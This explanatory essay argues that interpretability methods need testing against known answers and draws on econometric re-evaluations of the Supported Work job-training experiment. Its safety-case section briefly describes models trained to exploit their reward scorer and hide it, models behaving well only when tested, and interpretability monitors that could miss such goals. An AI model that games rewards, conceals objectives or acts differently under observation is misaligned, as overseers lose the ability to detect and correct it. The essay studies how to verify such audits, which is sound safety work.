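# Validating Interpretability Methods Against Ground Truth: Lessons from Econometrics

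## Why must interpretability methods be checked against known answers?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of a neural network to find out how the network arrives at its outputs. An interpretability method infers, from a network's internals, what the network represents or how it computes something. For example, a researcher might use one to conclude that a group of internal numbers tracks whether a statement is true, or that a few components perform the addition when a language model adds two numbers. These conclusions are hard to check because nobody wrote down the network's computation, as a programmer does in source code. A wrong explanation can therefore look as sensible as a right one, and researchers usually have no known answer to compare it with.

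A network's internals are numbers, called weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the outputs improve, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. In a language model, each token (a word or a piece of a word) gets a long list of activations, and each layer of the network uses the weights to combine these lists into new lists for the next layer. Anyone who has the model can print out every weight and activation, but as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues note in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a large language model's activations run to billions of numbers and are notoriously hard to interpret.

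An explanation can fit all the available data and still be wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar requires a choice, and the model produces the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron (a single unit of the network) that causes the masculine word and is active on every sentence about a doctor, but in the sentences used, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Then "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well. The difference matters because if the neuron detects doctors, the model infers gender from profession, a bias somebody ought to fix, whereas if it detects men, it only passes on the person's gender, which is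 harmless. More sentences of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. A sentence about a male nurse might, but the researcher has to think of testing one, and nobody supplies a list of the rival explanations for a real model.

### The methods

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. If a model rates a film review as negative, an attribution method might assign most of the total score to the word "dull".

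A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, counts confusing the two among the basic ways in which interpretability claims go wrong.

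Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of entries, called features, and learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few of them. Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is active.

A language model's last step turns the final layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step early, to the activations of a middle layer, to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. Activation steering is more intrusive because the researcher adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model is running and watches how the output changes.

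An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained to play a guessing game, in which it must steer the user towards a secret word ("tree") without saying it. They collect the game-playing model's activations during the game, insert them into the oracle's prompt, and ask the oracle what the word is.

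Circuit discovery is the search for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. A common check is to switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the network still does the task.

Most interpretability methods produce an output for any network. Attribution always produces scores, an autoencoder always produces a dictionary, and an activation oracle can write a fluent answer even when the activations don't contain one. So the fact that a method produced an explanation, even a readable and plausible one, is weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

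### A search that finds nothing

A wrong explanation may only waste some time when a researcher is exploring a model out of curiosity, but it has worse consequences in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

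Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objectives state what must be true for the system to be safe enough; in their sketch for an AI system, the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case applies, such as who can use the model and with what safeguards. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

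AI companies have begun to write safety cases. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot that Anthropic produced for its model Claude Opus 4, which dealt with the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend (misalignment). The 60-page document took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

An interpretability finding would serve as evidence in such a case, for example "we looked for a hidden objective and found none". A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but does not disclose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an undramatic example, a model that researchers deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and then trained further not to reveal this. Behavioural tests can miss such an objective because the model may behave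 well whenever it can tell it is being tested. Examining the model's internals seems to offer a way around this problem.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, states as one of its main claims that the company's assessment "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The assessment drew on simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use, outside testing and interpretability investigations. Anthropic also argued that its training was unlikely to produce such goals and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them, and it cited trials of its auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models. It conceded that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from those alone. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's later report, says that Anthropic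 has since raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

How much "we found none" is worth depends on how often the method would have found a hidden objective if there had been one. Call that detection rate *d*. Let *f* be the rate at which the method raises a false alarm on a model with no hidden objective, and let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the model has one. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a search that finds nothing is

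*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Take *p* to be 10% and *f* to be 5% (invented figures, but the pattern doesn't depend on them).

| Detection rate *d* | Probability of a hidden objective after "we found none" |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the method raises the alarm equally often with and without a hidden objective, so the search provides no information. The investigators would report the same result in all four cases. Unless someone has tested the method on models where the answer is known, nobody knows which row applies. A reviewer can guess at *d*, but then the safety case rests on the guess, and the interpretability work adds no support of its own. Since the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, a result from an untested method should not change the decision.

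Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, outlines a safety case built on interpretability. The developer would use dictionary learning, the family of techniques that includes sparse autoencoders, to find "features of high concern", such as one for the intention to carry out a harmful plan, and would monitor them in deployment. If these features activated more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

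Goldowsky-Dill asked in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, a series of brief forum posts, how anyone would find these features. By construction, they are rarely active in harmless use, but current automated labelling techniques need examples of a feature being active. The developer therefore has the fewest examples of the features that matter most to the argument. Months of inactivity in a monitored feature might mean that the model never formed a harmful intention, but might equally mean that the developer was monitoring the wrong feature. Grosse did not present the outline as finished, and said that none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

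*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out several arguments a developer might use to show that a model is not covertly pursuing its own goals. It acknowledges that there is no scientific consensus on what evidence would validate the assumptions behind these arguments.

Some specialists in safety engineering would give little weight to a search that found no problems, even if the method were good. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI tend to present a system as safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it at release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests before release are only one step among many. That seems right about safety cases as a whole, but any part of the case that rests on a search still needs a detection rate.

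### The same problem in economics

Economists have long faced a version of this difficulty. Suppose a government runs a job-training programme and wants to know how it affected participants' earnings. The effect is the difference between what they earned afterwards and what they would have earned without the training, but only the first is on record.

In a made-up example, participants earn an average of $7,000 a year after the training and would have earned $6,000 without it, while people who never enrolled earn $9,000. The estimand, the quantity the economist wants to recover, is the average effect of the training on those who took it, here $1,000. An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate. The simplest one subtracts the average earnings of people who stayed out from the average earnings of people who took part. It gives $7,000 − $9,000 = −$2,000, so the programme appears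 to have reduced participants' earnings.

An estimator's bias is its average estimate over many samples minus the estimand, or E[θ̂] − θ. In the example, the bias is −$2,000 − $1,000 = −$3,000, because the people who enrolled were poorer to begin with. A survey ten times the size would give a more precise estimate but would not reduce the bias.

Ground truth is an answer known independently of the method under test. In this example, the $1,000 is ground truth, and we know it only because the example is invented. No survey can record what the participants would have earned if they had stayed at home. A randomised experiment comes close to supplying that figure. If a lottery decides which applicants get a place, the losers resemble the winners on average, so the losers' earnings can stand in for the missing $6,000.

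Often no lottery decided who got the training, so economists use observational estimators, which try to correct for differences between the trained and untrained groups, such as age, schooling and earlier earnings. Each correction depends on assumptions that the data can't fully check, but it produces a definite dollar figure whether or not those assumptions hold. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested several such estimators on a job-training programme whose effect a real experiment had already measured.

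An interpretability method is in much the same position as an observational estimator, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating it as one. The activations are the data, the explanation is the estimate, and the estimand is whatever fact about the network the explanation is meant to capture. When nobody can check an explanation directly, the reason to believe it has to come from the method's record on cases with checkable answers. How far the comparison holds depends on what could serve as the lottery for a neural network.

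## How did a job-training experiment expose unreliable estimators?

In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to Americans who had great difficulty finding work: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. The Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation, which ran the programme, guaranteed each participant a job for 9 to 18 months. Participants also met often with a counsellor. Unlike other federal training programmes of the time, this one chose among qualified applicants by lottery. Applicants who lost the lottery got no help from the programme.

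The lottery was meant to measure the programme's effect, but it also let economists test their methods. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, kept the people who had won a place and replaced those who had lost with people from two national surveys. He then applied the estimators that economists used when they had no experiment. An estimator that worked should have roughly matched the lottery's estimate. Most did not, and the worst was off by more than $16,000 a year, for men who earned about $6,000.

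### The answer from the lottery

LaLonde analysed men and women separately. His male sample had 297 men in the treatment group and 425 in the control group. The whole experiment covered about 6,600 people, but many missed their interviews, and LaLonde needed a full calendar year of earnings both before and after the programme.

In 1975, before the training, both groups of men earned about $3,000. In 1978 the treatment group earned $5,976 on average and the control group $5,090, so the estimated effect was $886 a year. For women it was $851. All of LaLonde's amounts are in 1982 dollars.

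These figures estimate the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT, which is the average effect of the training on the people who took it. Let *Y*(1) be what a person would earn in 1978 with the training and *Y*(0) what the same person would earn without it, and let *W* = 1 for the people who took part. Then

ATT = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *W* = 1] = E[*Y*(1) | *W* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *W* = 1].

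Subtracting the control group's average earnings from the trainees' average gives an estimate of the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). The ATT is the sensible quantity to estimate here because, as Imbens and Xu (2025) point out in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, there is little reason to ask what this programme would do for people with stable jobs and good wages.

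The benchmark is not very precise, with a standard error of $476 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$50 to $1,820. We can't use it to tell whether an estimator that gives $600 is better than one that gives $1,100, but we can use it to rule out one that gives −$8,000.

### Replacing the control group

LaLonde drew his substitutes from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows a national sample of households from year to year, and the Current Population Survey (CPS), the source of the official unemployment rate. His version of the CPS included Social Security earnings records. He took 2,493 male heads of household from the PSID and 15,992 men from the CPS. Nearly all of them were quite unlike the trainees, who were 25 years old on average. Of the trainees, 73% had dropped out of high school and 17% were married. The PSID men were 35 on average, 31% had dropped out and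 87% were married. They had earned an average of $19,056 in 1975, about six times as much as the trainees.

LaLonde knew this was a problem, so he also made narrower groups that met some of the programme's entry conditions. PSID-2 contains the 253 PSID men who were out of work in the spring of 1976, and PSID-3 contains the 128 of them who had also been out of work in 1975. CPS-2 contains the 1,283 CPS men who were out of work in March 1976, and CPS-3 contains the 305 of them whose 1975 income was below the poverty line. Including the two full groups, he had six comparison groups for the men.

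He applied seven estimators to each. The simplest subtracts the comparison group's average 1978 earnings from the trainees'. Another makes the same comparison after using a regression to adjust for age, schooling and race.

Two more estimators, known as difference-in-differences estimators, compare growth in earnings instead of earnings in one year, one with an adjustment for age and one without. The trainees earned $15,997 less than the full PSID group in 1975 and $15,578 less in 1978, so the estimated effect of the training is the change in that gap, a little over $400. The subtraction removes any difference between the groups that stays the same over time, but the estimate is wrong if people joined the programme after a year of unusually low earnings. Men in the experiment's treatment group had earned $2,860 two years before the programme and only $1,472 in the year before it. Economists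 had seen this fall in other training programmes and call it the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. Some of these men's earnings would have recovered without the training, and difference-in-differences includes that recovery in the estimated effect.

Two more estimators account for the dip by comparing trainees with people who earned the same amount in 1975, again with and without other adjustments. The last estimator adjusts for every recorded characteristic, including marital status, employment in 1976 and whether the person lived in a large metropolitan area.

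LaLonde's estimates for men, in dollars a year, were as follows. The second column uses the real control group.

| Estimator | Controls | PSID-1 (all) | PSID-2 | PSID-3 | CPS-1 (all) | CPS-2 | CPS-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in 1978 earnings | 886 | −15,578 | −4,020 | 697 | −8,870 | −4,095 | −1,300 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling, race | 798 | −8,067 | −3,482 | −509 | −4,416 | −1,675 | 224 |
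| Difference-in-differences | 847 | 425 | 484 | 242 | 1,714 | 226 | −1,637 |
| Same, adjusted for age | 856 | −749 | −650 | −1,325 | 195 | −488 | −1,388 |
| Holding 1975 earnings constant | 897 | −2,380 | −1,364 | 629 | −1,543 | −1,850 | −1,396 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling, race | 802 | −2,119 | −1,694 | −552 | −1,102 | −782 | 17 |
| Adjusted for everything on record | 662 | −1,228 | −792 | 397 | −805 | −319 | 1,466 |

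With the real control group, all seven estimators gave between $662 and $897, so the choice of formula hardly mattered. With the substitute comparison groups, 30 of the 42 estimates were negative, and a government relying on any of those 30 would have concluded that the training made men poorer. Narrowing the comparison groups improved the crude estimators' results considerably, but improved the others' less reliably.

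The estimate nearest to $886 is $697, which comes from PSID-3 with no adjustment. Adjusting for age, schooling and race, which most economists would regard as an improvement, changes it to −$509.

### Tests that did not find the good estimates

Economists in 1986 usually checked whether a model was consistent with the data and rejected it if it was not, rather than picking one of these 42 numbers at random. LaLonde therefore wanted to know whether the estimators were accurate and whether such checks would have led a careful economist to the accurate ones.

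One of LaLonde's checks was what economists now call a placebo test, which applies a method to an outcome the treatment can't have affected to see whether it reports an effect when the true effect is zero. LaLonde used earnings in 1975, before the training began. With the real control group, the estimated effect on 1975 earnings was $39, or −$21 after adjusting for age, schooling and race. The adjusted estimate was −$7,624 with the full PSID group and −$4,654 with the full CPS group, so these estimators had not made the groups comparable. Researchers can test an interpretability method in a similar way by running it on a network that has nothing to find.

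The test ruled out the worst estimates, but it also ruled out some good ones. With women from the PSID who had received welfare in 1975, one regression gave an effect of $870, only $19 from the benchmark. But the same regression showed a gap of about $1,500 in 1975 earnings, so hardly any economist would have reported the $870 estimate.

Passing the test did not guarantee an accurate estimate either. A narrower group of 118 PSID women, who had received welfare in 1975 and were out of work when surveyed in 1976, closely resembled the women in the programme. They were older, but similar in schooling and race, and their 1975 earnings were within about $100. Every estimator LaLonde tried on this group gave an answer of about $3,000, while the true figure was about $850. LaLonde remarked that a researcher who did not know which of the two sets of estimates came from an experiment would have had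 no way to choose between them.

LaLonde couldn't run the placebo test on the estimators that hold 1975 earnings constant, because he had only one year of earnings from before the programme and these estimators already used it for adjustment. They were also the estimators an economist would have preferred, given the dip in earnings before the programme. Their estimates for men ranged from −$2,380 to $1,466. Imbens and Xu write that goodness-of-fit tests were of little help in predicting which models would agree with the experiment.

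LaLonde also tried a more ambitious approach, the selection model that James Heckman had proposed in 1978. People who enrol may differ from others in ways that no survey records, such as motivation, and a regression can't adjust for what isn't in the data. Heckman's method tries to correct for these differences in two steps. The economist first models who takes part, and uses that model to estimate how much the unrecorded traits associated with taking part or not should raise or lower each person's earnings. The economist then adds this estimate to the earnings regression as a correction term. The method requires assumptions about how the unrecorded traits are distributed, and it works better if some recorded variable affects enrolment but not earnings.

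The selection models mostly did better. With the full CPS group, their estimates for men ranged from −$22 to $213, compared with −$805 from the most complete regression. With the full PSID group, they ranged from −$1,333 to −$667. Across both groups, the estimates still spanned about $1,500 and all fell below the benchmark. They also depended on which variables the economist assumed to affect enrolment only.

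LaLonde concluded that evaluations without an experiment "may contain large and unknown biases". Fraker and Maynard (1987), in *The Adequacy of Comparison Group Designs for Evaluations of Employment-Related Programs*, ran a similar test on the same programme with comparison groups from the CPS. They too found that the estimates depended on the model and on how the researcher built the comparison group. They saw no way to tell in advance whether a study of this kind would give a valid answer. Policymakers seem to have noticed the problem, since by the time LaLonde's paper appeared, the US Department of Labor had tentatively decided to use random assignment at some sites of its next large training programme.

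Heckman and Hotz (1989), in *Choosing among alternative nonexperimental methods for estimating the impact of social programs*, thought this far too pessimistic. They objected that earlier critics had shown that estimators disagree without systematically discussing how to choose among them. When they reanalysed the Supported Work data, a simple testing procedure eliminated the estimators that disagreed with the experiment. The check on earnings before the programme is a test of this kind.

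This is a serious objection, because a method that often fails is still usable if researchers can detect its failures. But for the 118 PSID women, the checks passed and the estimate was wrong by $2,000. Imbens and Xu add that the tests could rule out particularly poor estimators but could not distinguish among the many that fitted the data reasonably well and rested on different assumptions. They report that the approach was not widely adopted afterwards.

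### Calculating the bias

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, continued the dispute with a different subset of the men. They argued that one year of earlier earnings was too little to judge a training programme, particularly given the dip, so they kept only the men for whom they could also obtain 1974 earnings, 185 from the treatment group and 260 from the control group. They selected these men only by when they entered the lottery and their earlier employment. Neither depends on who won, so the subset is still a valid experiment.

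The effect in this subset was $1,794, more than twice the $886 in LaLonde's sample, although the programme was the same. The subset has a larger share of men who had been out of work for a long time, and the training seems to have helped them more. The estimand is an average over the people in the sample, so its true value depends on who is included.

LaLonde's design is known as a within-study comparison, because the observational and the experimental estimate share one of the experiment's groups, usually the treatment group. It gives a direct estimate of an estimator's bias:

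estimated bias = observational estimate − experimental estimate.

For the Dehejia–Wahba men, Imbens and Xu report that the plain difference in earnings between the trainees and the full CPS group is −$8,497. Subtracting the experimental estimate of $1,794 gives an estimated bias of −$10,291. With the PSID group, the difference is −$15,204 and the estimated bias is −$16,998.

It is worth writing out what the −$10,291 consists of. Let *T*, *C* and *S* be the average earnings of the trainees, the controls and the survey group. The bias of the plain difference is

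(*T* − *S*) − (*T* − *C*) = *C* − *S*.

The trainees' earnings cancel out, so the bias is the amount by which the untrained men in the experiment earned less than the untrained men in the survey. Researchers can also estimate the bias of a more elaborate method by applying it to the control group and the survey group. Nobody in either group had the training, so the correct estimate is zero. Calónico and Smith (2015), in *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration*, credit Heckman and several colleagues with pointing this out in 1998.

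Both formulas only estimate the bias, because every average in them comes from a sample. The $1,794 estimate has a standard error of $633. This uncertainty matters little when the estimated bias is −$10,291, but it matters a great deal when choosing between two methods that miss by $80 and $200.

### Matching

Dehejia and Wahba thought LaLonde's estimators had failed largely because they used thousands of surveyed men who were nothing like the trainees. A regression fits one equation to everybody. If most of the data are about married men in their thirties with steady jobs, those men largely determine the equation that the economist then applies to unemployed men of 25. Dehejia and Wahba therefore used only the few surveyed men who resembled the trainees.

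People who are alike in age, schooling, race, marital status and two years of earnings are hard to find. Dehejia and Wahba used the propensity score, which is the probability *e*(*X*) = Pr(*W* = 1 | *X*) that a person with characteristics *X* belongs to the treatment group. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin had proved in 1983 that among people with the same score, the characteristics in *X* have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. A researcher can therefore match people on one number instead of on all the characteristics.

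The result is the effect of the training only if two conditions hold. The first, unconfoundedness, is that among people with the same recorded characteristics, taking part is unrelated to what they would have earned without the training (*W* ⊥ *Y*(0) | *X*). This fails if, for example, the trainees were more determined than survey men with identical records, and no amount of data on *X* can confirm that it holds. The second, overlap, is that for every kind of trainee there are comparable people who had no training (*e*(*X*) < 1 for every trainee). A researcher can check this by comparing the scores in the two groups.

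Dehejia and Wahba estimated the scores with a logistic regression, adding terms until trainees and survey men with similar scores also had similar characteristics. They then dropped every survey man who scored below every trainee. This removed 12,611 of the 15,992 CPS men and 1,333 of the 2,490 PSID men. Overlap was still poor. In the PSID comparison, more than half of the trainees had scores above 0.8, but only 7 survey men did. Finally, they either matched each trainee to the survey man with the nearest score or compared averages within bands of similar scores.

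The results seemed to answer LaLonde's criticism. Matching gave estimates of $1,582 with the CPS and $1,691 with the PSID, and comparing men within bands gave $1,713 and $1,608, all close to the benchmark of $1,794. Ordinary regressions on the same men gave $972 with the CPS and $731 with the PSID. Part of the improvement over LaLonde's results came from the new data, since regression also did better when it included 1974 earnings.

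Dehejia and Wahba's own checks showed how much the estimates depended on 1974 earnings. When they left that variable out, the estimates from bands of PSID men fell to between −$1,023 and $482, although the CPS estimates held up fairly well. They suggested that such a disagreement between two comparison groups could serve as a warning when there is no experiment, because both groups should produce the same estimate if the recorded variables account for everything relevant.

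Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does matching overcome LaLonde's critique of nonexperimental estimators?*, applied matching to the larger sample LaLonde had used and to a further subset of Dehejia and Wahba's. The estimates were highly sensitive to the choice of sample and of variables in the propensity score. In an earlier working paper of the same title, the most robust estimator combined matching with difference-in-differences. The working paper attributes this to differencing, which removes biases that stay constant over time. These include biases that arise when participants and non-participants live in different places or answer different questionnaires, which matching on personal characteristics does not remove.

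Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that Smith and Todd had taken formulas for the propensity score that suited one sample and applied them to others. Each pair of treatment and comparison groups needs its own formula, chosen so that the characteristics balance. With a formula tailored to each pair, he came close to the benchmark every time. He then deliberately applied each formula to the other samples as a check on sensitivity. His results, in dollars:

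| Sample of men | Benchmark | CPS, tailored formula | CPS, formulas from other samples | PSID, tailored formula | PSID, formulas from other samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaLonde's | 886 | 880 | −1,419 and −473 | 863 | −37 and 247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's | 1,794 | 1,589 | 1,283 and 1,867 | 1,869 | 1,313 and 1,991 |
| Smith and Todd's | 2,717 | 2,705 | −77 and 184 | 2,711 | 417 and 1,494 |

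Dehejia argued that the matching estimates are fairly stable for the Dehejia–Wahba sample, but that those for LaLonde's sample, and to a lesser extent for Smith and Todd's, change so much with the formula that a careful researcher would not trust them. On this view, a good method can sometimes fail, as long as sensitivity to small changes in the formula warns researchers when it does.

That is a reasonable standard, but the tailored estimates are suspiciously close to their benchmarks. The $880 estimate missed by $6, although its standard error is $817, so even an unbiased estimator would typically miss by several hundred dollars. Four of the six tailored estimates are within $25 of their benchmarks. Dehejia chose the formulas by how well they balanced the characteristics, without looking at 1978 earnings, and says that this rules out data mining. But when he took the ten best-fitting formulas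 that substantially balanced the characteristics in LaLonde's sample, the estimates were neither close to the benchmark nor centred on it. The $880 estimate is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do with another defensible formula.

Stability can also mislead in the other direction. LaLonde's 118 PSID women gave nearly the same wrong answer under every estimator.

### The missing women

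By this time, almost everyone was working with the men's data. Dehejia and Wahba had recovered it from old tapes, but LaLonde's file on the women and his code were lost. Calónico and Smith rebuilt the women's data from the original records of the experiment and the PSID. They matched LaLonde's experimental sample sizes exactly, but their full PSID group had 679 women where his had 595, and they could not fully explain the difference. They could not find the CPS file with its linked earnings records.

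Calónico and Smith found considerably smaller biases than LaLonde did. A plain linear regression that adjusted for age, schooling, race and 1975 earnings missed the benchmark by less than $200 with either of the two PSID groups they used. With the PSID women on welfare, difference-in-differences adjusted for age missed by $498, compared with $1,509 in LaLonde's version. These results surprised Calónico and Smith, partly because earnings in their comparison groups were not very different from those in LaLonde's. The biases may have been small because women on welfare were an easier case. Their earnings tend to dip less before a programme, and whether they enrol seems to depend less on unrecorded traits that also affect earnings.

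The reconstruction also revealed problems in the original study. LaLonde's file of PSID men appears to contain duplicate records. His selection model used residence in a metropolitan area to predict enrolment, but one value of that variable perfectly predicts whether someone was in the programme. Calónico and Smith chose not to use the group of 118 women because LaLonde had selected them for being out of work at their 1976 interview. The lottery had begun by then, so employment was already an outcome, and selecting on it could distort the comparison. This may be why the group passed every test and still gave the wrong answer. These women were earning only $1,602 in 1979, compared with $3,819 for the experiment's control group, a gap that a check on 1975 earnings could not have revealed.

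### Estimators that agree with one another

Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data on these men using the methods economists use now, several of which rely on machine learning. They first improved overlap by trimming, which means dropping people who have no counterpart in the other group. In the CPS comparison, they dropped 21 of the 185 trainees and matched each of the remaining 164 to one man from the survey. In the PSID comparison, only 80 pairs remained.

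Trimming had the effect one would expect from Dehejia and Wahba's argument. In the untrimmed PSID data, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 depending on the method. After trimming, the estimates varied much less by method in both comparisons.

Trimming also changes what is being estimated, because the average effect for 80 trainees can differ from the average for 185. Imbens and Xu therefore recomputed the experimental benchmark for each trimmed sample. For the CPS comparison it was $1,911, and the trimmed estimates centred on it. For the PSID comparison it was only $306, and the trimmed estimates were all negative, though their standard errors were too large to show a real difference. If a method had given $1,700 for the 80 trainees in the PSID comparison, it would have looked accurate against the original benchmark of $1,794 but been wrong by about $1,400.

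What the modern estimators agree on is the difference between trainees and survey men with the same recorded characteristics:

E[*Y* | *W* = 1] − E{ E[*Y* | *W* = 0, *X*] | *W* = 1 }.

This equals the ATT only if unconfoundedness holds. If it does not, ten methods can estimate the quantity precisely and agree with one another, yet all be wrong about the training's effect. Roughly this happened when Imbens and Xu applied them to LaLonde's original male sample. With sufficient overlap, most of the estimates fell within fairly narrow ranges, and most were negative, although the experiment had found a gain of $886.

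Because the Dehejia–Wahba data include 1974 earnings, Imbens and Xu could run a better placebo test than LaLonde's. They used each method to estimate the effect of the training on 1975 earnings, adjusting for 1974 earnings and the other characteristics. The experimental estimate was close to zero. With the survey groups, every method produced a large negative estimate, even after trimming. This included the CPS comparison, where the same methods had produced estimates near the benchmark for 1978 earnings.

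A failed placebo test does not quite prove that the main estimate is wrong. The main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, which the placebo test must leave out, and that adjustment may remove the bias. Or the trainees may have differed in something no survey recorded, such as perseverance, and the 1978 estimate may be right by luck. Without the experiment, a researcher could not tell which explanation was correct.

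A dataset can pass this test. Imbens and Xu also analysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that included six years of earnings from before they won, and the placebo tests strongly supported unconfoundedness. The evidence was weaker for the women in the job-training data. Many modern methods came close to the experimental result, with large standard errors, but a placebo test on the number of children the women had in 1975 failed.

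### What a close match is worth

An estimator can land near the benchmark because its assumptions hold, or because it makes several errors that happen to cancel. Suppose, with invented figures, that survey respondents live in places with better jobs, which lowers the estimate by $2,000, and that trainees are more determined than one would guess from their records, which raises it by $2,000. The estimate will be exactly right. For the next programme, in a different town, the errors might be −$2,000 and +$500, and without a benchmark nobody will know that the estimate is $1,500 too low.

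The Dehejia–Wahba data suggest this kind of cancelling. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect separately for trainees with different characteristics. In the experimental data, these effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817. The same type of method, applied to the untrimmed CPS comparison, closely matched the experiment's average but gave individual effects from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of the trainees appeared to have lost money. The average was close even though many of the individual estimates were badly wrong. After trimming, the individual CPS estimates roughly matched the experimental ones, but the PSID estimates were still further off.

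A match also means less when researchers have tried many methods. Suppose twenty worthless estimators each have an independent 10% chance of landing within $200 of the benchmark. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If researchers publish only that one, readers will see a method that passed a test against a real experiment.

The Supported Work data have lost much of their value as a test because the right answer has been public since 1986. Anyone who develops an estimator on these data can see whether its results are getting closer to that answer. The data are also widely known. LaLonde's paper had more than 3,000 citations by May 2025, and *Tutorial for 'LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades'*, by Imbens and Xu, still provides the files for practice. A researcher can choose a formula without looking at the outcome, as Dehejia did, but that does not undo the field's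 choices about which subset of men to use, which survey to use, and which methods to write up.

Most methodological papers test estimators on the Dehejia–Wahba trainees with the CPS comparison group. Imbens and Xu find that estimates from this combination come unusually close to the experimental result, which makes it one of the easiest tests available. They suspect that it has given researchers "a false sense of confidence" in modern estimators.

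An estimator that misses a known answer by $10,000 is defective, however many people have already used the data, but a success needs confirmation on data that nobody has used to develop the method. The women's data came close to providing such a test by accident, since almost nobody had been able to tune an estimator on them for thirty years, and a plain linear regression did about as well on them as anyone could ask. But the women went through the same programme at the same time as the men, so economists had to repeat LaLonde's comparison with other experiments to find out when such estimators can be trusted in general.

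## When do observational estimates match experiments?

By 2005 economists had repeated LaLonde's comparison with enough job-training experiments to review the results. The reviewers found that observational and experimental estimates nearly always differed. The errors roughly cancelled when averaged over many studies, but this doesn't help a government that has only one.

In 2008 Thomas Cook, William Shadish and Vivian Wong reviewed 12 newer within-study comparisons, only two of them about job training, to find out which kinds of observational study match an experiment. The observational estimate was reasonably close to the experimental one in eight comparisons, close under some analyses but not others in two, and not close in two. In the eight successes, either a known cut-off determined who got the treatment, or the researchers had picked a comparison group that was similar from the start,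 or they had measured whatever led people into the treatment.

### Three conditions for agreement

A study that relies on a cut-off has a regression discontinuity design. In Kentucky, officials assigned unemployed people to job training by a single score, which predicted how likely they were to stay unemployed for a long time. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so the training is the likely cause of any jump in later earnings at that point. If *S* is the score and everyone at or above *c* gets the training, the design estimates

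lim<sub>*s*↓*c*</sub> E[*Y* | *S* = *s*] − lim<sub>*s*↑*c*</sub> E[*Y* | *S* = *s*] = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *S* = *c*],

provided that average earnings, with and without training, would change smoothly with the score. The result applies only to people near the cut-off.

Kentucky had also run a lottery among people with scores near the cut-off, which provided a benchmark for the same people. The estimated effect from the lottery was about $1,350 a year, and four regression discontinuity estimates were roughly $715, $845, $950 and $1,350. Cook, Shadish and Wong counted this as agreement because the differences were rarely statistically significant, though the lowest estimate is little more than half the benchmark.

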